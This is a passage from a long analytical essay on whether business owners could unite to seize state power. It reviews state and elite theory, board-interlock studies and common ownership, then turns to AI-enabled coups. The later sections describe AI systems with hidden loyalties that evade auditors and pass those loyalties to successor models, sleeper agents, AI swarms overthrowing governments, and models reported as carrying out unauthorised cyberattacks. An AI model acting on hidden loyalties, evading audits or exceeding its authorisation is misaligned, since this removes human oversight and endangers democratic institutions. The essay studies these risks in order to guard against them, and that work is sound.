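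Marx was hostile to the bourgeoisie and often wrote about it as if it had a single mind. Block thinks this was polemical shorthand. In his reading, investors each expected business to improve under a leader who promised order, whatever this meant for their political rights, and did not decide as a class to surrender power. Block concludes that such crude judgements make capitalism "peculiarly vulnerable to authoritarian regimes".

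### How far the investment threat reaches

One objection is that governments often pass laws that business opposes, and not only in wars and depressions. Block replies that state managers make concessions when workers push hard enough, because they also fear unrest and gain power when the state grows. They shape those concessions to offend investors as little as possible. Over time, he argues, the reforms that help capitalism tend to survive. Public education, for instance, met a demand from workers and also gave employers better-trained staff.

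This reply risks making the theory impossible to refute, since its defenders can always say that a lasting reform helped capitalism in the end. In a study of the New Deal, Skocpol (1980) argued that neo-Marxists of all kinds had given too little weight to political parties and state organisations as independent causes. Satisfaction also cannot fully explain the absence of coups, because business leaders who lose a fight over a law usually respond with lawsuits and more lobbying. Fear of prison, respect for the law, or the hope of winning next time might be restraining them.

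A more technical objection concerns the strength of the investment threat. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to test the theory that all governments under capitalism must protect the essential claims of owners. They found that the theory is false once the right taxes and transfers are in place, because investment can then continue under almost any division of consumption between workers and owners. But the expectation of such policies does reduce investment until they take effect.

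An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a government taxes profits at 50 percent when owners take them out to spend, but does not tax profits that they reinvest. An owner with $100 of profit can take it out now and keep $50, or invest it at 10 percent, take out $110 next year, and keep $55. Waiting still earns 10 percent, so the owner has no reason to invest less because of the tax. Now suppose the government announces the tax a year before it takes effect. The owner can take out the full $100 now, or invest it and keep only $55 next year, so the owner has good reason to take it out now.

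The threat that owners will cut investment is therefore strongest between the announcement of a reform and its start. Campaigns and parliamentary debates tend to lengthen this period in democracies. A government that survives it may be able to redistribute a great deal without a lasting fall in investment. Block's claim that state managers cannot risk frightening investors still holds for much of the time they spend deciding whether to go ahead. But if a reform succeeded, owners would have lost the protection that was supposed to make a coup unnecessary.

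Domhoff, who debated Block for about a decade, objects that business leaders organise far more than Block allows. In *Revising State Theory*, Block (1987) accepted that American businesspeople have disproportionate influence through government posts, lobbying, campaign money and personal contact with policymakers, and he regretted that scholars had neglected the subject. But he pointed out that left-wing parties in other countries have governed with few businesspeople in office and little business money, and most still made significant concessions to business. This is good evidence that investors have influence even without organised pressure, although some of those parties may have been moderate by conviction or may have wanted centrist votes.

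Block and Domhoff could both be right about ordinary politics, since business can benefit from the investment threat and also organise. Their disagreement would matter more if that threat failed. If Block is right, owners would have little practice in planning for their class as a whole and would be more likely to applaud a strongman than to plot together. If Domhoff is right, they would already have the contacts and habits of cooperation that a plot requires.

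## The case that large owners can act as one

The idea that business leaders habitually cooperate goes back at least to Adam Smith, whom defenders of free markets often count as their founder. He wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that employers were always in "a sort of tacit, but constant and uniform combination" not to raise wages. He acknowledged that people hear a lot about workers combining to raise wages and very little about employers combining to hold them down, but he thought that anyone who concluded from this that employers seldom combine was "as ignorant of the world as of the subject".

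Employers can keep wages from rising above the going rate without a meeting or a written agreement. Adam Smith noted that an employer who paid more faced reproach from his neighbours. Disapproval takes no effort or money, so nobody has to fund enforcement. Smith also explained that employers found it easier to combine than workers did because there were fewer of them, they had larger savings, and British law at the time forbade only workers' combinations. Most employers could live for a year or two on their savings, while many workers could not last a week without a job. Mancur Olson later developed the advantage of small numbers into a general theory of groups. Employers sometimes also agreed to push wages below the going rate, and they kept these agreements secret until they carried them out.

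Smith's account is good evidence that rivals can sometimes cooperate. But employers who keep wages down together profit every week and do not risk prison, so they need to trust each other much less than plotters would. Taking over a large modern state would also probably require people from different industries, who may want different things from the government. Elite theorists try to explain what could bring such people together.

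### Boards, clubs and policy groups

In *The Power Elite*, C. Wright Mills described a small, connected group of people who ran the largest corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch of the US government. They had similar backgrounds and moved easily between these worlds, as when a general retired and joined a company's board. Chu and Davis (2016), in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, quote his remark that on corporate boards "we find a heavy overlapping among the members of these several elites". Mills thought the group's members could make plans once it existed, although he did not think a plot had created it.

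If Mills was right, a business coup would be easier than it looks, because business leaders would already know the generals. But his description is seventy years old, and The New Republic's *Whatever Happened to the Power Elite?* argues that business, the military and government no longer set the national agenda together.

Domhoff, who has developed Mills's idea since the 1960s, puts less weight on the generals than Mills did. He defines the power elite as the directors and trustees of companies, and of nonprofits that companies control through funding or board seats. Some of his early work was about places such as the Bohemian Grove, a retreat in the California redwoods where executives and politicians spend part of the summer together. He thinks people who meet in exclusive settings come to trust each other and so agree on policy more easily. They work out policy in what he calls the policy-planning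 network, in which foundations pay for research, think tanks turn it into proposals, and executives discuss the proposals with experts in groups such as the Council on Foreign Relations. Domhoff grants that the power elite has a moderate wing and an ultraconservative one, though some large companies have directors in the policy groups of both.

His history of American labour law shows how the two wings can unite. In 1933, moderate business leaders suggested a National Labor Board to deal with a wave of union organising, and the heads of General Electric, Standard Oil of New Jersey and DuPont were its most important business members. Senator Robert Wagner then proposed a bill under which a union that won a majority vote would represent every worker in the bargaining unit. Letters between the three executives show that they turned against the bill because it threatened the company-sponsored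 councils they preferred to unions. The moderates joined the hardliners in a massive campaign against it, but Congress passed it in 1935 and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1937. In the meantime, many corporations had stockpiled guns and dynamite, hired spies to infiltrate unions, and organised small groups to attack activists.

This is good evidence that a shared threat can unite business leaders from different industries, and that some of them will use violence to protect their control of the workplace. But they used the violence against workers, not the government, and fought the law itself with lobbying and lawsuits. They also lost, even though they were united and had far more money than the unions.

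In *The Inner Circle* (1984), a study of large companies in the United States and Britain, the sociologist Michael Useem argued that a small group of directors who each sat on several boards helped to unite big business. Someone who sits on the boards of a steelmaker, a carmaker and a bank has to consider what suits all three, and may come to think about what is good for business in general. Useem called this "classwide rationality". He found that these directors were more likely than other executives to serve in government and in policy organisations.

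Useem's inner circle could help settle the disputes over tariffs and taxes that are supposed to divide business leaders, because some of its members are directors of companies on both sides. But they can only recommend a compromise, which a steelmaker's board, for example, is free to reject.

### The defence of wealth

In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters argues that the very rich share an interest in defending wealth, whether or not they are friends or their companies share directors. He defines oligarchs as people with fortunes large enough to use in their own political defence. They may disagree about religion, trade and foreign policy, but each has a fortune that other people might want to take.

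Winters sorts oligarchies mainly by who supplies the force that protects property. Warlords protect their own property and fight each other. In some societies, such as the Roman Republic, armed oligarchs have ruled together. In others, one oligarch has dominated the rest and protected their property as long as it suited him, as Suharto did in Indonesia. In countries like the United States, courts and police protect property, so the rich have given up arms and direct rule. Taxation is the main threat left to them, and they pay lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to reduce it.

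In Winters's account, oligarchs agreed to disarm in exchange for secure property, so they would have a reason to take up arms again if a government stopped protecting that property.

But billionaires can often defend their wealth without each other's help, for example by moving money abroad or hiring a better tax lawyer. The Russian business leaders who stood by when Putin prosecuted Khodorkovsky were probably each protecting their own wealth.

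### How researchers measure unity

Domhoff argues in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* that the study of power should begin with organisations. This is practical because organisations publish lists of their directors. A person who sits on the boards of two companies creates a tie between them, called an interlocking directorate, or interlock. The number of ties grows quickly with the number of boards, since a director on *n* boards creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ties. The lawyer Vernon Jordan, who sat on nine boards for much of the 1980s and 1990s, therefore created 36.

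When enough companies share directors, news can travel through the whole corporate world in a few steps. Chu and Davis illustrate this with a flu virus. If it had infected the board of J.P. Morgan Chase in January 2001, it could have reached 80 percent of the thousand largest American companies by May through monthly board meetings alone.

American law has banned most interlocks between direct competitors since 1914, but executives from two rival companies can still sit on the same bank's board, so researchers also count indirect ties through banks. These may matter more for unity than direct ties because they can connect rivals, whom competition is supposed to keep apart.

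A list of directors shows who meets, but not whether they agree. To find out, Mizruchi compared the political behaviour of 57 large American manufacturers in *The Structure of Corporate Political Action* (1992). For each of the 1,596 possible pairs of companies, he measured how far their political action committees, which raise money for election campaigns, had supported the same candidates. This let him test whether pairs with certain ties were more alike than pairs without them. Chu and Davis report that companies whose executives served on the same bank boards gave to similar candidates.

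Mizruchi also compared companies' testimony to Congress. Testimony shows agreement between companies more clearly than donations do, because a witness has to say which side of a bill the company is on, while two companies may support the same senator for unrelated reasons. Neither measure fully separates the effect of meeting from the effect of having similar interests to begin with. Companies might also choose bank directors who already share the bank's politics.

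The campaign for the North American Free Trade Agreement, which removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico, was a harder test because some American industries stood to lose from Mexican competition. The sociologists Michael Dreiling and Derek Darves studied it in 2011 by comparing pairs of companies, much as Mizruchi had, and found that social ties mattered as well as economic interests. *The Collective Organization of America's Business Leaders* (Foureault, Ajdacic and Bühlmann, 2023) cites earlier work by Dreiling in which membership of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, explained why companies strongly supported such agreements.

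The Roundtable appointed executives in important states as "state captains", who met their senators and representatives. Its coalition also bought advertisements in the districts of undecided members and donated early to their campaigns. Congress approved the agreement in 1993 over the opposition of organised labour.

Dreiling and Darves give a good example of large companies overcoming a collective action problem on a national scale, though these companies could recruit openly, which people plotting to seize state power could not do.

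### The fractured elite

Some of the best evidence against business unity comes from Mizruchi, who began his career with the opposite view. In a 2021 Niskanen Center podcast interview, *The Role of the Corporate Elite in Politics, with Mark Mizruchi*, he recalls joining a research project on interlocks in the late 1970s because he wanted to understand how the wealthy and powerful made the country undemocratic. He now thinks the corporate leaders of that time "looked pretty good" compared with their successors.

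In *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013), Mizruchi argued that large companies were united and politically moderate after the Second World War but lost their ability to act together from the 1970s on. Their leaders worked through groups such as the Committee for Economic Development, which business executives and a few academics had founded in 1942 to plan for the peace. They accepted unions and sometimes supported higher taxes, mostly because they thought this would protect the system they benefited from.

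Mizruchi names three forces that held business leaders together: a government that regulated business and had public support, unions that were too strong to destroy, and the large commercial banks. Because the banks lent to many industries, they cared about the economy as a whole and could mediate between companies whose interests clashed. They could also punish troublemakers, as Mizruchi says they did with the financiers James Ling and Saul Steinberg in the late 1960s. A secret alliance of rivals would need such a mediator.

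Inflation, foreign competition and new regulations then led business to fight back. In the late 1970s, companies defeated a bill to strengthen unions, even though President Carter supported it and it had seemed certain to pass. Union membership fell from 35 percent of American workers in the mid-1950s to less than 12 percent by the turn of the century. The takeovers of the 1980s also made executives worry about their own company's share price, and the banks lost much of their central role. Mizruchi and Hyman (2014) argue in *Elite fragmentation and the decline of the United States* that business leaders split partly because their victory over the government and the unions left them with little reason to organise.

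Mizruchi (2020), in *Large Corporations Contributed to Our Political Polarization*, attributes some of the American right's extremism to the decline of leadership by big business. In his account, a united corporate elite was a moderating influence, so unity among business leaders does not by itself imply that they would want to overthrow a government.

Chu and Davis provide the clearest numbers on the loss of ties. In 1974, more than 90 people served on five or more major American boards, and in 1994 at least 75 still did. By 2012, only one person, the university president Shirley Ann Jackson, sat on five boards of companies in the S&P 500, a list of 500 of the largest. To find out why, Chu and Davis assembled data on more than 27,000 directors of companies in the broader S&P 1500 from 1997 to 2010.

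| Chu and Davis's measure | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Directors on six or more S&P 1500 boards | 17 | 0 |
| Directors on exactly five | 44 | 11 |
| Companies with more than 20 interlocks | 62 | 1 |
| Average interlocks per S&P 1500 company | 7.14 | 4.98 |
| Average steps between two connected S&P 500 companies | 3.21 | 4.23 |

The reason seems to be a change in hiring. In 1997, a director with three or more seats was about 2.2 times as likely to gain another within a year as a director with one seat. By 2009, such a director was 0.66 times as likely. Most of this change came between 2002 and 2003, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Boards that had seen a director with many seats as distinguished began to worry that the director was too busy to pay attention. In 2004, an influential firm that advises shareholders began recommending votes against anyone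 on more than six boards.

Chu and Davis also ran simulations, which suggested that the thinner network was less able to unify companies politically. *The "Inner Circle" In 2022* (Singh, 2023), a student thesis that extends their methods to later years, also reports strong declines in interlocks after 2010, although women and non-American directors became better connected.

These numbers count against Useem's theory, but they don't show that business leaders fell out. Companies stopped hiring busy directors for reasons that had little to do with politics, and executives who no longer meet in a boardroom can still telephone each other. The averages also describe more than a thousand companies, whereas a plot might need only ten people who trust each other, and ten such people could exist in a badly divided business community. The loss of interlocks is therefore better evidence against a broad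 political front than against a small conspiracy.

### Domhoff's reply

Domhoff argues that the policy-planning network, rather than bank boards, originally held business together, and that network still exists. He also rejects the idea of a postwar truce with labour, because he thinks companies never stopped trying to get rid of unions. He thinks business leaders have been at least as united since 1980 as they were before, and points to achievements including weaker unions, lower taxes on themselves and more international trade.

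Some later research supports him. Murray and Jordan (2019) argue in *Sources of Continued Corporate Dominance* that a stable inner circle of well-connected people and a growing policy-planning network have made up for the loss of board ties. An earlier study by Roy Barnes, which Foureault and colleagues discuss, offers more mixed support. Barnes found that the network became less cohesive even when he counted ties outside business, but also that the elite had moved from private clubs to think tanks since the 1990s, which suggests that they were becoming more political.

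Foureault and colleagues studied the outside activities of 1,472 directors and executives of the leading American companies in ten sectors in 2018. These people belonged to 5,590 organisations, including charities, universities, lobbies and think tanks. Their memberships linked 93 percent of the people and organisations into a single network. The Business Roundtable had the most members from this group, with 100, followed by the Council on Foreign Relations with 83. David Rubenstein of the private equity firm Carlyle belonged to 39 organisations, through which he could have met 303 other members of the elite.

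In 2018, 56 percent of leaders of companies founded by 1945 belonged to at least one political organisation, compared with 43 percent of leaders of younger companies and 24 percent of hedge fund leaders. Leaders of older companies also had more ties to each other than expected by chance. Leaders of younger companies, which included all the technology firms in the sample, had fewer than expected and tended to connect with people from older companies instead. So the industries that had grown fastest were not the best organised.

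Foureault and colleagues don't claim to have settled the dispute. Their data cover one year, so they cannot show whether unity rose or fell, and the gap between old and new companies could itself be a kind of division. Shared membership is also weak evidence of a relationship. The researchers usually did not know when someone had belonged to an organisation, so they counted affiliations over whole careers, and two people listed as members of the same organisation may never have met.

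The sociologist Andrew Collins has recently defended Domhoff's side with three empirical examples. Mizruchi replies in *Fractured? Yes. Reconfigured? Maybe. Unified? Unlikely* that Collins misreads the evidence for the fracturing thesis and that each example has flaws, though the "Maybe" in his title leaves open the possibility that business leaders have found new ways to work together.

In his reply, Domhoff infers unity partly from success, reasoning that business leaders could not have won so much if they were divided. This inference works only if a group needs unity to win, and more data on think tanks would not settle whether it does.

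### Larger gains with less unity

*The power of fragmented elites* (Mizruchi and Chu, 2025) argues that a group doesn't always need unity to make economic gains. In the mid-twentieth century, large American corporations were fairly united, but the corporate elite's economic gains relative to the rest of the population were at historic lows. Business has since become fragmented, and those gains have reached historic highs while the average American's standard of living has stagnated. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unity produced gains.

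Mizruchi and Chu explain this with what they call "inadvertent robust action". The idea of robust action comes from Padgett and Ansell's *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, a study of how one family came to control Florence. The Medici were the only link between some of the city's elite families, so those families depended on them. Different people could also read different intentions into what Cosimo de' Medici did, and opponents find it hard to resist someone whose aims they cannot identify. In Mizruchi and Chu's version, a disorganised elite gets this advantage without anyone intending it.

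Suppose business leaders unite behind a law that would cut corporate taxes by $100 billion. Unions and newspapers know what to oppose, and a politician who votes for the law has to defend the whole sum. If 500 companies instead each lobby for a separate exemption worth $200 million, the total is the same, but few voters will hear about any one exemption, and opponents have no leader with whom to negotiate a compromise.

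Mizruchi and Chu offer a possible mechanism, but it may not explain American inequality. Salvatore Babones published a comment on the paper in the same issue of *Theory and Society* (2025), and they titled their reply *It's a theoretical, not an empirical, piece*. Other explanations fit the same facts. Strong unions and an active government may have both limited what owners could take and given them a reason to unite. When those opponents weakened, owners would have gained more and cooperated less, even if unity always helped them.

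Owners can also gain without passing Dahl's test of resources and unity, as when governments cut taxes to attract investment. Mizruchi and Chu's argument therefore casts more doubt on whether owners need unity to gain than on whether they need it to carry out a plan. This matters for coups because five hundred companies may obtain $100 billion in tax exemptions without coordinating, but they would have to coordinate to arrest a cabinet.

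Mizruchi's history also suggests that business leaders stay divided only while they have no strong opponent. In the 1970s, when they thought they were under attack, they organised quickly.

### Owners with shares in every rival

Shared ownership may be replacing some of the unity that shared directors used to provide. Large fund managers such as BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street invest other people's savings in almost every big American company, including competing ones. Suppose a fund owns 7 percent of each of two airlines. If one airline cuts its fares, gains $10 million in profit and costs its rival $15 million, the fund gains $0.7 million on the first and loses $1.05 million on the second. The fund would be better off without the fare cut, even though someone who owned shares only in the first airline would benefit from it.

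In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), the economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested whether common ownership, where the same investors hold shares in competing companies, affects US air fares. The standard index of market concentration squares each company's percentage share of the market and adds up the results, so four airlines with 25 percent each score 2,500. The economists used a modified index that takes shared owners into account. If the same investors owned all four airlines in equal proportions, the modified index would be 10,000, the same as for a monopoly. They found that fares rose on routes where common ownership increased, and estimated that fares were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. The pattern remained when they looked only at ownership changes caused by BlackRock's purchase of another large fund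 manager.

In 2022, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the evidence and concluded that common ownership did not raise fares. They found that the airlines' market shares, which the modified index includes along with ownership, accounted for the index's correlation with prices. It is also unclear how a fund would reduce competition. It might vote for executive pay that doesn't reward aggressive price cuts, or simply leave managers alone, but neither would be an agreement among airlines.

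If common owners do influence companies, they could also influence how those companies act in politics. If a steel tariff moves $1 billion from a carmaker to a steelmaker, a fund that owns 5 percent of each company gains $50 million and loses $50 million, so it has no reason to take a side. Common ownership could therefore remove some of the conflicts of interest that are supposed to keep business divided, at least for the owners. The managers of the two companies would still disagree, because each manager's pay and career depend on one company.

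Fund managers have so far shown little sign of leading business politically. Foureault and colleagues found that the leaders of asset management firms were among the least connected in their sample, and that only 44 percent of them belonged to a political organisation. These firms also differ from Winters's oligarchs because most of the money they invest belongs to other people, who can withdraw it. Their votes can help replace a company's directors, but shareholders cannot legally order a company to break the law. A fund manager who asked hundreds of companies to join a coup would also have to reveal the plan to hundreds of boards.

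## The case that advanced AI makes collusion unnecessary

Even if every large owner in a country agreed on a coup, other people would have to occupy the ministries, collect the taxes and keep the power stations running. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this dependence central to their 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. They write that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that did the same work would end this dependence, so a coup could require the agreement of only a handful of people, or of one.

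Dean Ball applies similar reasoning to taxation in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026). Ball runs a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies might adapt to AI, though the views are his own. States pay soldiers and police with taxes on what people earn and produce, so they need people to be willing to pay. If data centres generated the revenue and machines did the policing, he argues, rulers might no longer need to bargain with the public. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals often become less accountable to their citizens.

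A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret, and one person with obedient machines does not need to approach anyone. Suppose each person the plotters approach has a 2 percent chance of reporting them, independently of the others. A plot that needs 200 people then has about a 2 percent chance of staying secret, while a plot that needs five has about a 90 percent chance.

Forethought's argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. Such systems would surpass the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and would control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. If they used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock by 2030. Robots are a harder problem. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that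 a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that larger-scale production could bring this below $1, but they acknowledge that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

### How one leader could replace many supporters

Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader who replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only his orders would remove this protection. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be unconditionally loyal by default, since lawmakers and the public will press for systems that follow the law, especially in the armed forces. But leaders have legitimate authority and everyday reasons to want obedient staff. It is also hard to specify what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about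 what is legal. During a war, a government might deploy systems before anyone had settled such questions.

In one of Forethought's examples, an AI company is replacing its senior engineers with an AI system. Some engineers want the system to refuse unethical orders, but managers argue that this would harm productivity, so it refuses only illegal ones. Even if nobody at the company is planning a coup, its chief executive ends up with a workforce that will carry out some orders that human engineers might have refused or reported.

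AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the institution that uses them while working for someone else. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, because this took a lot of technical work. The danger grows once AI systems do that work, because fewer people see how an AI company builds its models. A system with a hidden loyalty could then pass it on to the systems it helps to develop, long before an army buys one of them.

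It is uncertain whether auditors could find such a loyalty. Detection methods will also improve, and Forethought does not claim that hiding a loyalty must be easier than finding it. But auditors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or lack full access to its training data.

The third danger is that a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves. When Forethought published its report, many employees of AI companies could use the latest models, and the public got restricted versions months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably limit access even among their staff, but a chief executive could demand an exception. Automation would also replace the researchers who now need access to do their jobs. In the extreme case, one person would have sole use of millions of systems better than any human adviser.

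These dangers reinforce each other. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to build hidden loyalties into later systems, and a head of state with exclusive access to superhuman advice could use that advice to get obedient systems into the army. A coup would not require a fully automated army. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. This fits Davidson's account of soldiers who join whichever side seems to be winning.

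A lone plotter needs only two of the four steps to a joint seizure, wanting power and commanding force, because there is nobody to agree with beforehand or quarrel with afterwards. If each step has a 50 percent chance, a group succeeds about 6 percent of the time and a lone plotter 25 percent. The chance of commanding force through machines may be far below 50 percent for now, but it doesn't have to be very high for a lone plotter to have better odds than a group of rivals.

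### What competition could still prevent

If one company could use AI to seize state power, its leader would not need to trust a competitor. Even if rivalry still kept business leaders from colluding, it would not prevent a takeover.

Competition might also protect the state by letting rivals with similar AI check one another. One company's systems could search a competitor's for hidden loyalties or help to defend government networks. This is partly why Forethought wants armed forces to develop their systems with AI from several independent companies. The technologist Ramez Naam, who wants AI to spread widely, similarly writes in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that developers should "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs".

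The protection that competition offers depends on how close the rivals are in ability. If one company is years ahead of nine others, they can do little to check it.

By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test of scientific knowledge. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to shrink, partly because of cost. Davidson and his co-authors cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. Because training costs so much and serving an extra customer costs little, the industry has many features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several.

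AI could also speed up AI research, which would turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its systems begin to make research go ten times faster. In the next six months it makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. The rival may later get the same boost, but by then the leader could have used its advantage to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage them.

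Governments might also reduce the number of projects. A US congressional commission has called for an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. A government could merge the leading projects to pool their compute or to keep their models away from terrorists and rival states.

Naam rejects the comparison with a natural monopoly. He argues that competition between several companies already makes a monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the risk further. If he is right, one of Forethought's main reasons for expecting fewer projects is weak. But a sudden acceleration in research or a government merger could still leave one project far ahead.

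Forethought thinks a serious risk remains even if several companies are equally capable. Executives or officials could still misuse their positions inside each project, and the newest models could still be kept from the public. A president who persuaded the army to buy robots that put his orders above the law would not need any company to be ahead of the others. An ordinary conspiracy would also be easier with only a few leading companies, because three companies form three pairs that have to trust each other, while twenty form 190.

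Competition can add to the danger, because companies and armies that fear falling behind have a reason to deploy AI before it is safe. Gautam Mukunda, in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, the Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column, argues that AI companies' valuations make sense only if one of them becomes a monopolist. He thinks that if none does, they will compete for power with each other and with the state, which could make the struggle more intense. He mentions a Democratic primary in New York in which AI billionaires spent more than $29 million. This is evidence that AI companies want political influence, but the money went into an election, and different companies or their leaders backed different candidates.

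In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues go further and argue that people could lose control of their institutions without anyone plotting to take it. In their view, economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A company that keeps its human workers when AI is cheaper will lose out to one that replaces them, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens do well. Competition drives this process. Block's account of investment also requires no conspiracy, but in it state managers still need voters to have jobs.

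In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Hadshar imagined a version of this outcome in which elections continue. Voters would choose whichever candidate offered the best material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment. This might not count as a seizure of state power, since the oligarchs need not break any law, but most of the public would still lose its influence.

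### Estimates of the risk

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

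Someone who doubts these assumptions should expect a lower risk from this source. For example, if there is a 50 percent chance that both hold, the 23 percent contributes about 12 percentage points to the overall risk. If alignment fails, powerful AI systems might take control from everyone, including the people who tried to use them for a coup.

Most of the 23 percent involves a head of government. According to Nonplus, the two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only an AI company leader total about 8 percent. That figure is not higher mainly because the company's own government could see the company's power growing and step in.

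In these estimates, therefore, most of the restraint on a company leader comes from governments rather than rival companies. An alliance with the head of government would remove much of that restraint. The head of government would bring legal authority and command of the armed forces, and the company would bring the AI. This partnership between business and the state would not require rival companies to agree on anything.

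The 23 percent also includes outcomes other than coups. For example, an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies may already control his own state, so he would not need to seize it. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that business leaders will take over a government.

Nonplus made the estimates, which have wide ranges, by combining gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut feelings. Breaking a question into parts can make a forecaster's reasoning easier to check, but the result still depends heavily on the guesses. For example, a forecaster might give a company a 40 percent chance of gaining a commanding lead, its leader a 40 percent chance of then trying to take power, and the government a 50 percent chance of failing to stop the attempt. Multiplying these invented figures gives 8 percent. Lowering all three by ten points gives about 4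 percent, and raising them by ten points gives 15 percent.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) argues more broadly that forecasters of AI catastrophe should examine the paths to disaster and the assumptions behind seemingly precise numbers. Its two writers claim no special knowledge of AI but have spent years criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment. Nonplus does at least set out the paths and admit where the numbers come from. The ranking of the paths is probably more useful than the percentages, because it rests on a reason that others can dispute, which is that a company has to get past a government.

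### Whether the technology is close, and whether it will spread

One objection is that the necessary AI does not exist. Forethought agreed in April 2025 that all three dangers depended on AI much more advanced than existed then, and on governments and armies using disloyal or overly obedient systems. AI has since improved quickly. In December 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* that the leading models were solving complex problems on their own and that some had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. But holding a capital city would be far harder than breaking into a company's computers.

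Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the gap could close soon. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), he warns that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a summary of Christiano's view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to do this within a year.

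Christiano worries mainly about AI that acts against everyone's wishes, rather than about a chief executive who uses it to take power. Still, a system able to overthrow a government on its own could presumably do so for someone it obeyed. His forecast is also a personal judgement, and it gives only a one in three chance that such a system appears within the year. Forethought's case for preparing now does not depend on a date that early, since rules and inspection methods take time to develop.

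Another objection is that technology spreads, so no small group will keep powerful AI to itself. Economic power is also still widely spread. According to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1 percent. AI can help the public too. Page's *AI and democracy* (2026) describes citizens using AI agents to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with their earlier statements. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes AI as a crucial tool of repression but also as a means for activists to organise, and finds that autocrats now have far more trouble hiding corruption.

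These benefits are real, but people can have wide access to AI without having access to the strongest AI. Companies will probably keep their most dangerous systems from the public, and if progress accelerates, models released six months late could be far weaker than the ones inside the company. Equal access might not produce equal power either, since activists with the same model as the government would still lack its police and prisons. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* points out that a government can combine AI with its security apparatus to repress its citizens, and that a developer could share its systems widely but keep almost all of the profit.

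The protection that the spread of AI offers depends mostly on how far the public's systems lag behind the strongest one and how much harm that system can do before others catch up. Naam accepts something like this, saying he would reconsider his preference for wide access if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

### Oversight and conflicting safeguards

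Company leaders are unlikely to succeed alone, nonplus thinks, mainly because governments might notice a plot before the plotters were ready. The chance of detection depends on the kind of plot. A company that built a private army would need factories, energy and raw materials, although Forethought argues that automated design and production would make even this easier to hide. A hidden loyalty in an AI system might leave no trace outside the company's own computers. Company leaders could also conceal how capable their internal systems were, and in April 2025 no law required them to disclose it.

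Public oversight was still weak in autumn 2026. The White House accord that the largest American AI companies signed in September recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026) points out that the accord gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. That may change, since the Associated Press reports that the Democrats, who are about to regain control of Congress, want action on AI. But Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview for 80,000 Hours that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed may not work at the speed of AI.

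A watchful government offers less protection if its leader is one of the plotters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in an interview that Obsolete quotes in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Asked whether he would hand his company's technology over to the government, he said one government could abuse it "just as easily as a single company could". He preferred some form of joint oversight by several democracies.

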